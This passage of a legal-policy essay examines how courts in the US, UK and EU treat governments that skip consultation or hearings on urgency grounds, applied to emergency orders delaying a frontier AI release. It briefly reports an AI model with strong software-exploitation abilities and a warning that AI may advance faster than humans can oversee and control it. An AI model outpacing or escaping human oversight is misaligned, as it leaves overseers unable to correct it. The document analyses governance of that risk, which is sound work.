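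The dissenting judges objected that the vaccines had been available for most of the year and that the department had spent about two months writing an urgent rule. The majority replied that two months was not unreasonable for preparing a 73-page rule. This reasoning would help an agency regulating AI, since drafting a technical rule takes time even when the danger is immediate. But the argument is weaker if officials could have published an outline and taken comments while they drafted.

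Judges rejected the excuse in *Mack Trucks*. The Environmental Protection Agency had issued an interim rule that let the engine maker Navistar pay penalties and keep selling engines that failed new pollution limits. Competitors that had spent money to meet the limits sued. The court found that the rule would avert no threat to safety, security or the environment, and would only protect Navistar from the results of its own choices.

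In *Sorenson v. FCC* (2014), the same court considered a rule intended to save money in a fund that paid for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. The communications regulator said that rising demand was about to exhaust the fund. The judges accepted that a financial emergency could in principle be good cause, but the regulator had not shown when the money would run out. They also decided for themselves whether good cause existed instead of deferring to the regulator.

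Courts are even less likely to accept urgency as an excuse when the agency caused it. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York cancelled a road safety agency's decision to indefinitely delay higher penalties for cars that failed fuel economy standards. The agency had argued that it couldn't consult the public first because the penalties were about to take effect, but it had known the date for months. If courts accepted that argument, an agency could avoid its duty to consult by waiting until a deadline was close.

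Courts tend to be more lenient when an agency cites a security threat. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted good cause for rules that let the FAA revoke the licences of pilots whom security officials considered a threat. The FAA issued the rules more than a year after the attacks of September 2001, so it had time for a short comment period. The court emphasised the possible danger to aircraft and passengers, and did not hold the delay against the agency.

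Agencies use the exception often. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that from 2003 to 2010 agencies published no advance proposal for about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of others. They cited good cause for 77 per cent of the major rules in the office's sample that skipped this step. Many of these rules made routine changes to payment rates or carried out detailed instructions from Congress, so the figures do not mean that agencies declared emergencies hundreds of times a year.

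The same study gives reason to doubt promises to consult later. Agencies issued 123 of the major rules in its sample without an advance proposal. They invited comments on 77 of these after issuing them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of the 77. People who comment on a rule in force must also persuade an agency that has already committed to it.

Good cause has also become a way to remove rules. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use it when repealing regulations that they judged unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. The argument, which doesn't depend on an emergency, was that comments on an unlawful rule are "unnecessary". An agency could use the same argument to repeal an AI safety rule that was issued without comments.

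### Foreign affairs and the AI Diffusion Rule

The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function", because publishing a proposal may damage negotiations or reveal to a hostile government what to expect. Unlike good cause, the exemption does not depend on how much time is available.

Courts have tried to keep the foreign affairs exemption narrow, because almost any rule about trade, migration or technology has some effect abroad. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asks whether ordinary rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". In 1980 it applied the exemption to a measure against Iranian visitors during the Tehran hostage crisis, but in 2018 it declined to do so for restrictions on asylum.

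In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio published a determination that would greatly widen the foreign affairs exemption. It classifies all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border as a foreign affairs function, which would cover almost any restriction on foreign access to an AI model. The determination does not bind judges, but agencies can now cite it.

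The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 looks like a typical use of this exemption, since it governed which countries could buy advanced American chips. Close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains a specific exemption for export controls, so the Commerce Department did not have to prove either a foreign affairs function or an emergency. The Act also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions. A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but not make the usual claim that a rule was arbitrary and capricious.

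The dates show how little the later comments could have changed:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues the interim final rule, effective at once |
| 15 January | The rule appears in the Federal Register |
| 20 January | President Biden leaves office |
| 13 May | The bureau announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it |
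| 15 May | Comments close, and companies would have had to start complying with most of the rule |

Comments on the interim final rule were due the same day companies had to start complying, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore could not have read the last comments and changed the rule before that deadline. For some provisions, the compliance date was a year after publication (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

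The rule gave companies 120 days before most of its requirements applied, which left them time to stockpile chips. That weakens a defense the government could have offered for its silence before January, that advance notice would have let buyers stockpile. The defense is good in principle and resembles the D.C. Circuit's example about financial manipulation. The more obvious deadline was the change of president a week after the rule came out. Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, complained at the time that officials had drafted the rule in secret.

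In May the new administration abandoned the rule just as quickly. It promised to publish a formal notice of the rescission and to issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The exemption made it easy both to issue the rule and to abandon it. A comment period might not have saved the rule, since the new administration disliked the policy itself, but companies spent four months preparing for requirements that never applied.

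### Urgency as a political label in the EU

EU law has a similar problem with legislative proposals, except that the European Commission has largely decided for itself what counts as urgent. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined three groups of complaints about proposals the Commission had prepared without its usual impact assessments and public consultations. The proposals concerned migrant smuggling, farm subsidies and companies' duties to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment.

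The European Commission argued that its "Better Regulation" rules, which normally require these steps, were not legally binding. The European Ombudsman replied in her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) that by publishing the rules, the Commission had limited its discretion and created a legitimate expectation that it would follow them. The rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but do not define it. She wrote that the Commission's reading would let its leaders make any situation urgent by saying it was.

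The supply chain proposal was the weakest of the three on this point. The Commission had called competitiveness a matter of "critical urgency", but a "priority" on its website and in supporting documents. Anjinho held that the two terms have different meanings. A government can treat a policy as a priority for years, but an urgent measure has to respond to something that will happen if the government waits.

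She also found that haste had affected the Commission's internal checks. Its departments normally have ten working days to comment on each other's proposals, or at least 48 hours under a faster procedure. They had less than 24 hours for the supply chain proposal, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening, and the Commission kept no record of why. Officials consulted the four main farming organisations on the farm subsidy proposal, but no environmental groups. The Commission published the evidence for that proposal more than nine months later, when the law had been in place for seven months.

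The Commission's case for urgency on the subsidies was stronger than the lack of records suggests. Farmers were protesting across Europe, some of them violently, and Parliament and the member states passed the changes in two months. But the protests do not explain why officials had time to hear from farmers and not from anyone else. The same difficulty arose in *Article 39*.

In April 2026 the Commission listed what it would consider when judging urgency: actual or expected shocks and crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines and "political context". The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June but called "political context" too vague. Ombudsman Anjinho remained concerned that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. She also doubted that an early call for evidence was enough, because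 people need a chance to comment once the Commission has worked out its preferred options.

### The AI omnibus

The Commission published the digital omnibus on AI, its proposal to amend the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, six days before the Ombudsman's findings. Its main purpose was to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing. Most of these rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The duties on developers of general-purpose models were already in force.

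Campaigners made much the same complaint as in the earlier cases. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups including Amnesty International, objected that the Commission had relied on "reality check" meetings with industry and had carried out no robust impact assessment. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that contributed to the joint paper, said in its own *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had mainly invited companies to those meetings and had not used the advisory forum the AI Act provides for.

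This time, in its memorandum on the proposal, the European Commission justified the missing impact assessment by describing the changes as technical and saying that there were no real policy options to compare, rather than by citing urgency. It also listed several consultations, including a four-week call for evidence in autumn 2025 that drew 513 responses. The process was therefore more open than the one on farm subsidies, although respondents to the call had not seen the final proposal.

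The claim that the changes were technical is hard to accept. The law as passed delays the high-risk rules until December 2027 for many systems and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argued that the Commission estimated only the savings for business, when it could at least have compared the delay with keeping the original date. One proposal would have saved about €100 per company by ending the duty to register systems that their providers had classed as exempt, but legislators kept the duty in a weaker form.

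Legislators also faced a real deadline. The Commission reported that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities, so companies faced rules they lacked the means to comply with. The law changing those rules appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the 2 August deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) called this "the very last minute". But everyone had known the date for two years, and some of the delays were within the Commission's control.

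The Ombudsman's findings concerned the earlier proposals, so they do not establish whether the Commission prepared this one properly, but her distinction still applies. The approaching date explains why the postponement had to pass quickly, but not why the same law also reduced the information in the public register. EDRi even criticised the new ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, which its members might have been expected to welcome, because legislators had added it in a rush when the AI Act had its own procedure for updating the list of bans.

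### Questions for an urgent measure

Judges in England and the United States tend to ask similar questions, though in different words, when a government says it could not wait. The Ombudsman's criticisms address the same questions.

| Question | Where the answer helped the government | Where it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event and date? | The coming flu season in *Biden v. Missouri* | The undated shortfall in *Sorenson* |
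| Did the government create the urgency? | The sudden start of the pandemic in the Public First case | The approaching penalties in the 2018 fuel economy case |
| Could a shorter process have worked? | The research needed within days in the Public First case | The emails that left out one side in *Article 39* |
| Is the measure temporary? | The provisional suspension in *Pegasus* | The indefinite delay in the fuel economy case |

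Doing well on one of these questions does not make up for failing another. The *Article 39* regulations responded to a real crisis that the department had not caused, and they had an expiry date, but the minister still lost because a short process was available. Section 4713(c), the urgency exception used against Anthropic, follows a similar idea by postponing notice instead of cancelling it.

In the ten-day example, the minister can point to a release date ten days away and a test result that explains the danger. The second question, whether the government created the urgency, depends on facts that officials may not have thought to record. If the developer handed over the finished model last week, the government did not create the urgency. If the testers had it for two months and their report sat unread for three weeks, a court would have less sympathy. The developer might also argue that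 ministers had known for years that such a model was coming and should have set up a procedure. That is a fair political criticism, but a judge would care more about what officials did once they knew about this model.

The third question matters most here. The minister has time to hear one developer and probably to ask five for written comments, so urgency would justify shortening consultation to a few days but not skipping it. Urgency would be a much stronger excuse if the testers reported the danger on the evening before release. The minister could then follow *Pegasus* by imposing a delay of a week or two and hearing the developer before deciding whether to extend it. Skipping consultation would be much harder to justify for regulations without an expiry date, because the danger from one release does not make a permanent rule urgent.

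The national security excuse needs its own evidence. Telling the developer about its own model reveals little, but telling four competitors is riskier because a leak could alert attackers to a weakness before grid operators have repaired it. If the minister leaves the competitors out for that reason, a senior cybersecurity official should record the reason in writing before the decision and explain why a summary that left out the software's name would not have been safe.

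## What courts do about a breach, and how much time it costs

A minister who skips a consultation or hearing without a good excuse acts unlawfully, but a court will not always cancel the measure. Judges have considerable discretion over remedies, and Parliament sometimes requires them to refuse one. How much time the government loses depends mostly on which remedy the judge chooses and whether the measure stays in force until the judge decides.

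### The remedies

An English judge who finds a breach can choose among several orders:

- declaration: the judge states that the public body acted unlawfully, but the measure stays in place;
- quashing order: the judge cancels the measure;
- mandatory order: the judge requires the body to do something;
- prohibiting order: the judge forbids a step the body has not yet taken.

Courts usually quash an unlawful decision, which leaves the government free to try again. Cornerstone Barristers' *Remedies in Judicial Review* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court as explaining that a mandatory order makes the court "the primary actor", whereas after a quashing order the authority retakes the decision using its own judgement. If a minister orders an AI model delayed without hearing the developer, and a judge quashes the order for that reason, the minister can hold the hearing and make the same order a week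 later.

A declaration is more likely when quashing a decision would do too much damage. In *Hurley and Moore* (2012), two students challenged the regulations that let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year. The High Court found that the government had not properly considered its equality duties. It declined to quash the regulations because, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson, this would have caused administrative chaos. Universities had already planned their budgets around the new fees. Ministers could make a similar argument for an AI rule that companies had spent a year adapting to, but it would be much weaker for a new order against one developer.

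### When the breach made no difference

Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, a court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant "would not have been substantially different" without the breach. The court can still grant a remedy for reasons of "exceptional public interest". Before Parliament added this rule in 2015, judges could refuse a remedy on this ground only if the outcome would inevitably have been the same.

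In the leading recent case, *Bradbury and BBNPA* (Court of Appeal, 2025), a sheep farm in the Brecon Beacons National Park in Wales wanted to put a roof over the yard where it handled its animals. Manure from farms was polluting the River Wye, so the planning committee had to consider assessments of the roof's effect on the river before it gave permission. It voted on 21 March 2023 without them, and an official approved them later that day.

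The court held that the committee had acted unlawfully but refused a remedy. The assessments found that the buildings would not harm the river under certain conditions, which the committee had already imposed. Lord Justice Lewis said that judges should look at the decision the public body actually took and ask how the error affected it, rather than predict what the body would have done without the error. If they cannot tell how the error affected the decision, they should not normally refuse a remedy on this ground.

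Dr Bradbury argued that local people might have raised new objections if they had seen the assessments. The court replied that her examples, such as a limit on the number of sheep, did not arise from the assessments, so people could have raised them anyway. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a council published a 74-page noise report on a proposed wind turbine development the day before the meeting, leaving an objector no time to consult an expert.

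A developer that has not seen the government's test results is more like the objector to the wind turbines. The developer's engineers might have found a mistake in the tests or proposed a safeguard, and a judge cannot easily say what difference that would have made. The government would have a better chance under section 31(2A) if the developer later saw the results and found nothing wrong with them.

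Judges have often rejected the government's argument. Linklaters' *High Court quashes regulations due to breach of duty to consult* reports that, in the 2023 case about agency workers covering for strikers, the High Court was not persuaded that an open-minded minister would have been highly likely to make the same decision after a proper consultation. Gowling WLG's *Public law case update Q4 2025* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal held that the High Court was wrong to refuse a remedy against the Home Secretary.

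The government successfully defended a safety measure it had made quickly. On 15 September 2023, after several fatal dog attacks, the Prime Minister announced a ban on XL bully dogs, and the first restrictions took effect at the end of December. Mrs Justice Lang found that ministers had not considered the effect on disabled people and other protected groups at the right time, but she thought it highly likely that they would have made the same orders anyway. The claimants argued on appeal that orders creating criminal offences automatically met the "exceptional public interest" exception, but the Court of Appeal disagreed (Casemine's *Coulthard v Secretary of State*). The ministers' error concerned the ban's side effects rather than the evidence that the dogs were dangerous. A failure to hear a developer about the danger itself would be harder to excuse.

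### The asset-freezing orders of 2010

*Ahmed v HM Treasury* shows how fast a government can recover from losing in court. In 2006 ministers made two orders under the United Nations Act 1946, without a vote in Parliament, that let the Treasury freeze the assets of suspected terrorists and people on a UN list of al-Qaida and Taliban associates. One order applied to anyone the Treasury reasonably suspected of terrorism, and the other gave people on the UN list no effective way to challenge their listing in court. On 27 January 2010 the Supreme Court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The Treasury therefore lost on illegality, so a fairer procedure under the same Act would not have saved the orders.

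The Treasury asked the court to postpone quashing the terrorism order until 25 March and the relevant part of the al-Qaida order until 11 March. It accepted that postponement would not make the orders valid, but expected banks to keep the money frozen until the court's order took effect.

In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010), six of the seven UK Supreme Court judges refused to postpone the effect of their ruling against the government's asset-freezing orders. Lord Phillips reasoned that the orders had never had any legal effect, so a postponement would work only by misleading the banks. He would not have the court adopt a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Lord Hope dissented because he thought releasing the money might do irreversible damage to national security. The EU's Court of Justice had accepted a similar argument in its 2008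 *Kadi* judgment and let an asset freeze continue for three months.

Parliament then passed the *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010*, which treated the terrorism orders as valid:

| Date in 2010 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Supreme Court holds that the Treasury exceeded its powers |
| 4 February | Supreme Court refuses a postponement and quashes the provisions |
| 5 February | Government introduces the bill |
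| 8 February | House of Commons passes it |
| 9 February | House of Lords passes it |
| 10 February | Bill becomes law |
| 16 December | A permanent Act becomes law |
| 31 December | Expiry date in the temporary Act |

The government got its emergency Act passed 14 days after the first judgment and six days after the court quashed the rules, although it had asked for eight weeks. A minister making AI rules may not be able to act as quickly. The Treasury only had to revive rules it had already written, and it had known since April 2008, when the High Court first ruled against it, that it might lose. The emergency Act also saved less time than it appears to have, because Parliament still had to debate the permanent law later that year.

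A minister who loses only because of a missing procedural step can usually repeat the process without an Act of Parliament. This may still take longer than passing emergency legislation, as it did after *Greenpeace*, when the delay was eleven months. Sometimes the government never remakes the decision. After losing the agency worker case in July 2023, ministers consulted on the policy again that winter, but the government elected the following summer kept the old rule.

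### Postponed and forward-looking quashing

Parliament has since given judges clearer powers to avoid a gap like the one in *Ahmed*. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* added section 29A to the Senior Courts Act, for claims begun on or after 14 July 2022. A judge can now delay when a quashing order takes effect until a chosen date or limit its retrospective effect, and can attach conditions to either.

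The Act deals with Lord Phillips's objection. Until a postponed quashing takes effect, the law treats the measure as valid, so banks or AI developers that obey it would not be acting on a misunderstanding. Once the quashing takes effect, it normally also applies to the past. If the judge has removed that retrospective effect, a penalty a company incurred under the measure could remain valid.

Judges must weigh factors including the nature of the breach, the harm to good administration, the interests of people who would benefit from quashing or have relied on the measure, and any undertaking from the public body. The government had wanted judges to use the new powers unless they saw a good reason not to, but Parliament removed that presumption.

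Doughty Street Chambers' *Suspended quashing orders and rolling judicial review* describes an early use of a suspended quashing order in 2023. Kent council and the Home Office had an unlawful arrangement that limited how many unaccompanied child asylum seekers the council would look after. Mr Justice Chamberlain postponed quashing it to give them time to make lawful arrangements, and kept the case open to check their progress.

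The same approach would suit an AI safety regulation that a minister had made without consulting anyone. The judge could leave it in force for three months on condition that the minister consulted during that time. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, suggested that courts might become stricter about procedural duties if they can give a public body a second chance without cancelling its policy. But developers would have to obey an unlawful rule in the meantime, and officials may be less open to persuasion once a rule is in force.

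### Suspending a measure before trial

Most trials would come after a short delay had already ended, so a developer would probably ask for interim relief, an order that suspends the measure until the court decides the case. The judge first asks whether the claim raises a serious issue, then whether it would do more harm to suspend a measure that turns out to be lawful or to enforce one that turns out to be unlawful. In *Factortame* (1990), the House of Lords held that courts should not ordinarily stop the government from enforcing an apparently valid law unless the challenge looks particularly strong. It still granted interim relief to Spanish-controlled fishing companies that a new shipping law threatened with ruin.

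Safety usually counts heavily in this balance. In 1999 the president of the EU court hearing Pfizer's challenge to the ban on its animal antibiotic refused to suspend the ban before trial, because protecting public health took priority over the company's losses. American judges ask similar questions. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales, because it thought the harm to military readiness plainly outweighed the harm to the animals.

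A developer could reply that English law does not usually compensate a company for an unlawful government decision, so it could never recover its lost sales. But the harm could be greater if a court let the developer publish weights that nobody can recall and then found that the order was lawful. A judge might be more willing to allow a limited release to approved customers.

Courts can make these decisions within days. In June 2022 campaigners tried to stop the first flight taking asylum seekers to Rwanda, due on Tuesday 14 June. A High Court judge refused to block it on Friday 10 June, the Court of Appeal upheld that refusal on the Monday, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal on the Tuesday. The European Court of Human Rights intervened that evening, which stopped the flight. The Supreme Court ruled the policy itself unlawful seventeen months later, on 15 November 2023.

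### Vacatur in the United States

The American equivalent of quashing is vacatur. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges normally do so. They can instead send the matter back to the agency and leave the measure in force, which lawyers call remand without vacatur.

Courts usually decide whether to vacate, or cancel, a flawed agency action using the test from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), in which companies complained that the nuclear regulator had not properly explained the fees it charged them. The D.C. Circuit asked how serious the agency's error was and how much disruption vacating the fees would cause. It left them in place because the regulator might well be able to justify them, and cancelling them would have forced it to pay refunds. The court did the same with the Pentagon's listing of Hesai.

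Remand without vacatur resembles a postponed quashing order, but it usually has no deadline. An agency may take years to correct its mistake, or never correct it, and the company has to go back to court to speed it up. An English judge who postpones quashing must set a date, which gives ministers a reason to act. The remedy also depends on the type of breach. American courts often vacate a rule made without notice and comment, because otherwise an agency could ignore the duty and keep its rule.

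### Legal risk before any lawsuit

These duties have most of their effect before a case reaches court, when a government lawyer tells a minister that a plan will probably lose. On 8 September 2026 the Attorney General, Ellie Reeves, published new instructions for lawyers giving this advice. *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2026) sorts the chance that a challenge would succeed into four bands: below 30 per cent, 30 to 50, 50 to 70, and above 70.

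Even in the highest band, the decision is "proper and constitutional" if a "tenable" argument supports it, meaning one a government lawyer could put to a court without breaching professional obligations. Lawyers must call a plan unlawful only if no such argument exists. They must also advise on how likely anyone is to sue, what remedies a court might grant, and whether it might grant interim relief. In a letter to ministers the day before, the UK Government had said that it "can be right to act" when the legal risk is high.

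Jonathan Jones, the government's most senior legal official when it first issued such guidance in 2015, criticised the new version in *New government, new legal risk guidance*. He pointed out that "above 70 per cent" could in theory mean 99. Combined with the emphasis on whether anyone will sue, he argued, the guidance suggests that ministers may properly do something 90 per cent likely to be unlawful if no court will ever hear about it. He doubted that the guidance would change much in the daily work of government lawyers, and thought its real audience was ministers. The legal commentator David Allen Green made a related objection in *When should ministers avoid acting unlawfully?*, arguing that government should act lawfully even though most of what it does never reaches a judge, and that ministers who dislike a law are often well placed to change it.

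The guidance can reasonably be defended, particularly for AI. As it notes, ministers must sometimes decide while the law is uncertain, for example when they use a power for the first time. The first order to delay a frontier model would be such a case, and a minister who waited for certainty would never make it. The guidance also requires lawyers to set out the arguments on both sides fully where practicable, as well as saying whether there is a tenable argument.

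That defence works for open questions, such as whether a new statute covers a particular model, but it is weaker for a step the courts have already required. After *Bank Mellat*, a minister who has a week to hear a developer and refuses to do so has little uncertainty to rely on. The remedies add to the temptation to skip the hearing. If a court will probably leave a 60-day order in force and declare it unlawful a year later, a minister who looks only at consequences may decide that the breach would do them little harm.

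### Before release day and months afterwards

In the ten-day example, a court could intervene before release day but probably would not suspend an order. Suppose that on day 2 the minister orders the developer to wait 60 days, without first hearing the developer's case. The developer's lawyers could file an urgent claim on day 3 and might have a hearing on day 4 or 5. The judge would probably accept that the claim was serious but leave the order in force because of the danger to the grid. The developer would benefit more from a promise by the minister to hear its case within a few days and reconsider the order. Government lawyers would have good reason to offer this before the judge asked.

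If the minister follows the timetable that ends on day 8, the developer has only two days to go to court and a much weaker complaint. The judge might agree to an early trial within a few weeks, which could be soon enough to affect a 60-day order. An ordinary claim would take far longer. The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026) gives an average of around 16 months for challenges to major infrastructure projects.

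By then the order would have expired, so the developer could expect a declaration and some of its legal costs. It could also seek damages if it showed that the order had also breached its human rights, although Bank Mellat waited almost ten years for its settlement. Regulations with no expiry date would still be in force at trial. A judge who found that the minister should have consulted the five developers would probably either quash the regulations immediately or delay quashing them for two or three months to give the minister time to consult properly and decide again.

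## The argument that frontier AI risk needs rapid executive action

Losing in court can delay a government by months, and a consultation takes weeks even if nobody challenges it. Proponents of rapid executive action argue that ministers should not have to face either delay when the danger comes from a frontier model.

A model can gain a dangerous ability between one version and the next, and the government may find out only days before release. If the developer then publishes the weights, no later order can bring them back. Only the executive has the testers, the secret intelligence and the staff to act within a day. Duties to consult, to hear the company's case and to give reasons use up scarce time, and fear of a lawsuit leads officials to add more procedure than the law requires. The law should favour speed because a mistaken release might kill people, while a mistaken delay loses a developer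 some sales.

There is good evidence that dangerous AI abilities can appear quickly and that some of the harm is permanent, but much weaker evidence that procedural fairness duties are what delays governments.

### How quickly dangerous abilities appear

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear on how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws.

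A government that had planned by the trend would have expected a model like this in about November, so the timing would have surprised it. But officials could have inferred from the same trend that such a model would probably arrive within the year, and they could have had a procedure ready without knowing the month.

British testers also had some warning of Mythos. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons on 20 May that the AI Security Institute had engaged with Anthropic on the model before its deployment. That warning depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

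The pace may increase. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of a letter from the Institute to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question him several times a year. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The Institute wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. If the gap between models shrinks from six months to two, a twelve-week consultation prompted by one model will still be running when the next is released.

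Burnham also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The figure does not measure how fast the attacks themselves grew, because organisations may have become better at recognising them or more willing to report them. But ministers cannot wait for a more reliable measure, and a sharp rise in reports is a fair reason to move faster.

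### Harms that nobody can undo

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a mistake that cannot be reversed. The committee notes that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers still cannot undo an attack that a customer has carried out with the model.

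This is a strong reason to stop a release before it happens, but a much weaker reason to refuse the developer a hearing, because a pause, whether voluntary or ordered by the minister, removes most of the urgency.

Pausing a model can also be dangerous. The same model that helps an attacker break into power-grid software can help the operator find and repair the flaw, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first. A minister who blocks a model completely may leave the grid exposed for longer, especially if a rival model with similar abilities is a few months behind. The developer and the grid operators probably know more about this risk than the minister does.

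The committee observes that most of the companies building the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, which also puts them outside British jurisdiction. If one of them publishes a model's weights there, British ministers could not have prevented it by acting faster.

The government relied on this point in September, when it rejected proposals for an emergency power to switch off an AI model. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The Cabinet Office added that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than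 the government is, agreed that such a switch would "do little to protect you".

Britain's power to give orders to AI developers may be underrated. Much of the harm a model could do in Britain would come through British customers, and a developer with customers there has a reason to obey British orders. But if an order would achieve little, ministers have less excuse for making it without hearing the company.

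### Whether ministers are the best judges

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, made the best-known general case for trusting the executive in a crisis. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argued that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive during emergencies because it knows more and can act faster, and because there is no good reason to think it systematically panics. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they went further, arguing that legal limits on the presidency had largely stopped working and that elections and public opinion are now the main restraints on presidents.

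Advocates of rapid executive action used the 2008 financial crisis as one of their main examples. In September the Treasury asked Congress for up to $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets, in a three-page draft that would have barred court review. Congress passed a much longer version about two weeks later. The Treasury then used its broad powers to put much of the money into bank shares instead. A regulator that had to propose a rule, take comments and defend the rule in court could not have changed course so quickly.

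Critics have challenged both the psychology and the law in Posner and Vermeule's argument. Stephen Holmes, who teaches law at New York University, replied in 2009 that emergency room staff follow fixed protocols because they are under pressure. A nurse takes a minute to check a patient's blood type before a transfusion because doing so can prevent a fatal mistake. Richard Pildes, in a 2012 review of *The Executive Unbound* for the *Harvard Law Review*, thought Posner and Vermeule had underestimated how often presidents obey the law, partly because breaking it hurts them politically.

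The claim that the executive knows more is only partly true for AI. Ministers have intelligence reports and can call on government testers, but the developer knows how it trained the model, what its own tests found and which safeguards it can add before release. A hearing could therefore have corrected factual errors in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Posner and Vermeule were mainly comparing the executive with judges and legislators, who know less than either the executive or the developer. Their argument gives judges good reason to respect a minister's forecast about an attack on the grid, but it does not show that the minister can decide without the developer's evidence.

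Public opinion is also a poor check on decisions the public cannot see. Voters can punish a government that bans a popular product, but they will find it harder to judge an order that rests on a classified test or an unpublished framework like the one that followed the American executive order of June 2026.

British ministers have a simpler argument, based on elections. Lord Hermer, then Attorney General, wrote in March that the public had elected the government "on a mandate for change", according to PoliticsHome's *We cannot let the state be slowed by its own procedures*. This is a good argument against letting lobby groups or judges make the final decision, but consultation leaves that decision with ministers, and the voters had never seen the test results either. Labour's 2024 mandate included "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, which ministers have so far chosen not to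 introduce.

### The ministers' evidence on delay

Hermer's article was part of a campaign against unnecessary procedure. He counted 122 consultations since the start of the year, about two per working day. He also described a 2018 consultation on whether a few walkers could cross a small piece of ground in Lancashire for two hours on Sundays. Five years later, officials decided the same question needed a new consultation.

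On the same day, the UK government's *Ministers rip up consultation culture* announced a higher bar for putting new consultation duties into legislation. A pilot had found 131 such duties in ten pieces of legislation. In September, the government's *'Box-ticking' consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* put the total number of these duties at around 7,000, which officials had found with a purpose-built AI tool.

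The September announcement blamed duplicate consultations for a seven-year delay in adding folic acid to flour, which prevents serious birth defects. It also cited three public consultations between 2019 and 2023 on making owners microchip their cats, including a question about the legal definition of a cat.

The count of 7,000 indicates how common these duties are, but it does not measure the delay they cause. Complying with a duty to ask five trade bodies for their views might take a fortnight, and most of the 7,000 will be irrelevant to any particular decision. None of them can be a duty to consult before using frontier AI powers, since Parliament has not created any such powers.

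In the folic acid case, consultation took up roughly six months of the seven years, with one round of about twelve weeks in 2019 and another in 2022. The government's scientific advisers had first supported the policy long before 2019. The rules that ministers made in 2024 gave the milling industry until December 2026 to prepare. Food law requires public consultation except where the matter is too urgent.

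The cats are a better example of waste, though the law did not require most of it. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires ministers to consult the bodies they consider appropriate before making such regulations, but they can do this once, by letter.

Ministers could reply that the law still caused the repetition indirectly, because officials who fear losing a judicial review consult more than they need to. The September announcement called unnecessary consultations a "comfort blanket". This argument is the most plausible version of the claim, but it is hard to measure because nobody records which consultations officials held only out of legal caution. The English courts have also recently reduced the risk of losing such a review, particularly in *Eveleigh* and *Liberty*. A department that understood those cases would have less reason to hold a formal consultation just in case.

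The March announcement conceded that consultations are "necessary and helpful" where a policy affects a wide range of complex groups. Rules for frontier models would affect such a range, including developers, the businesses that build on their models, security agencies and the public.

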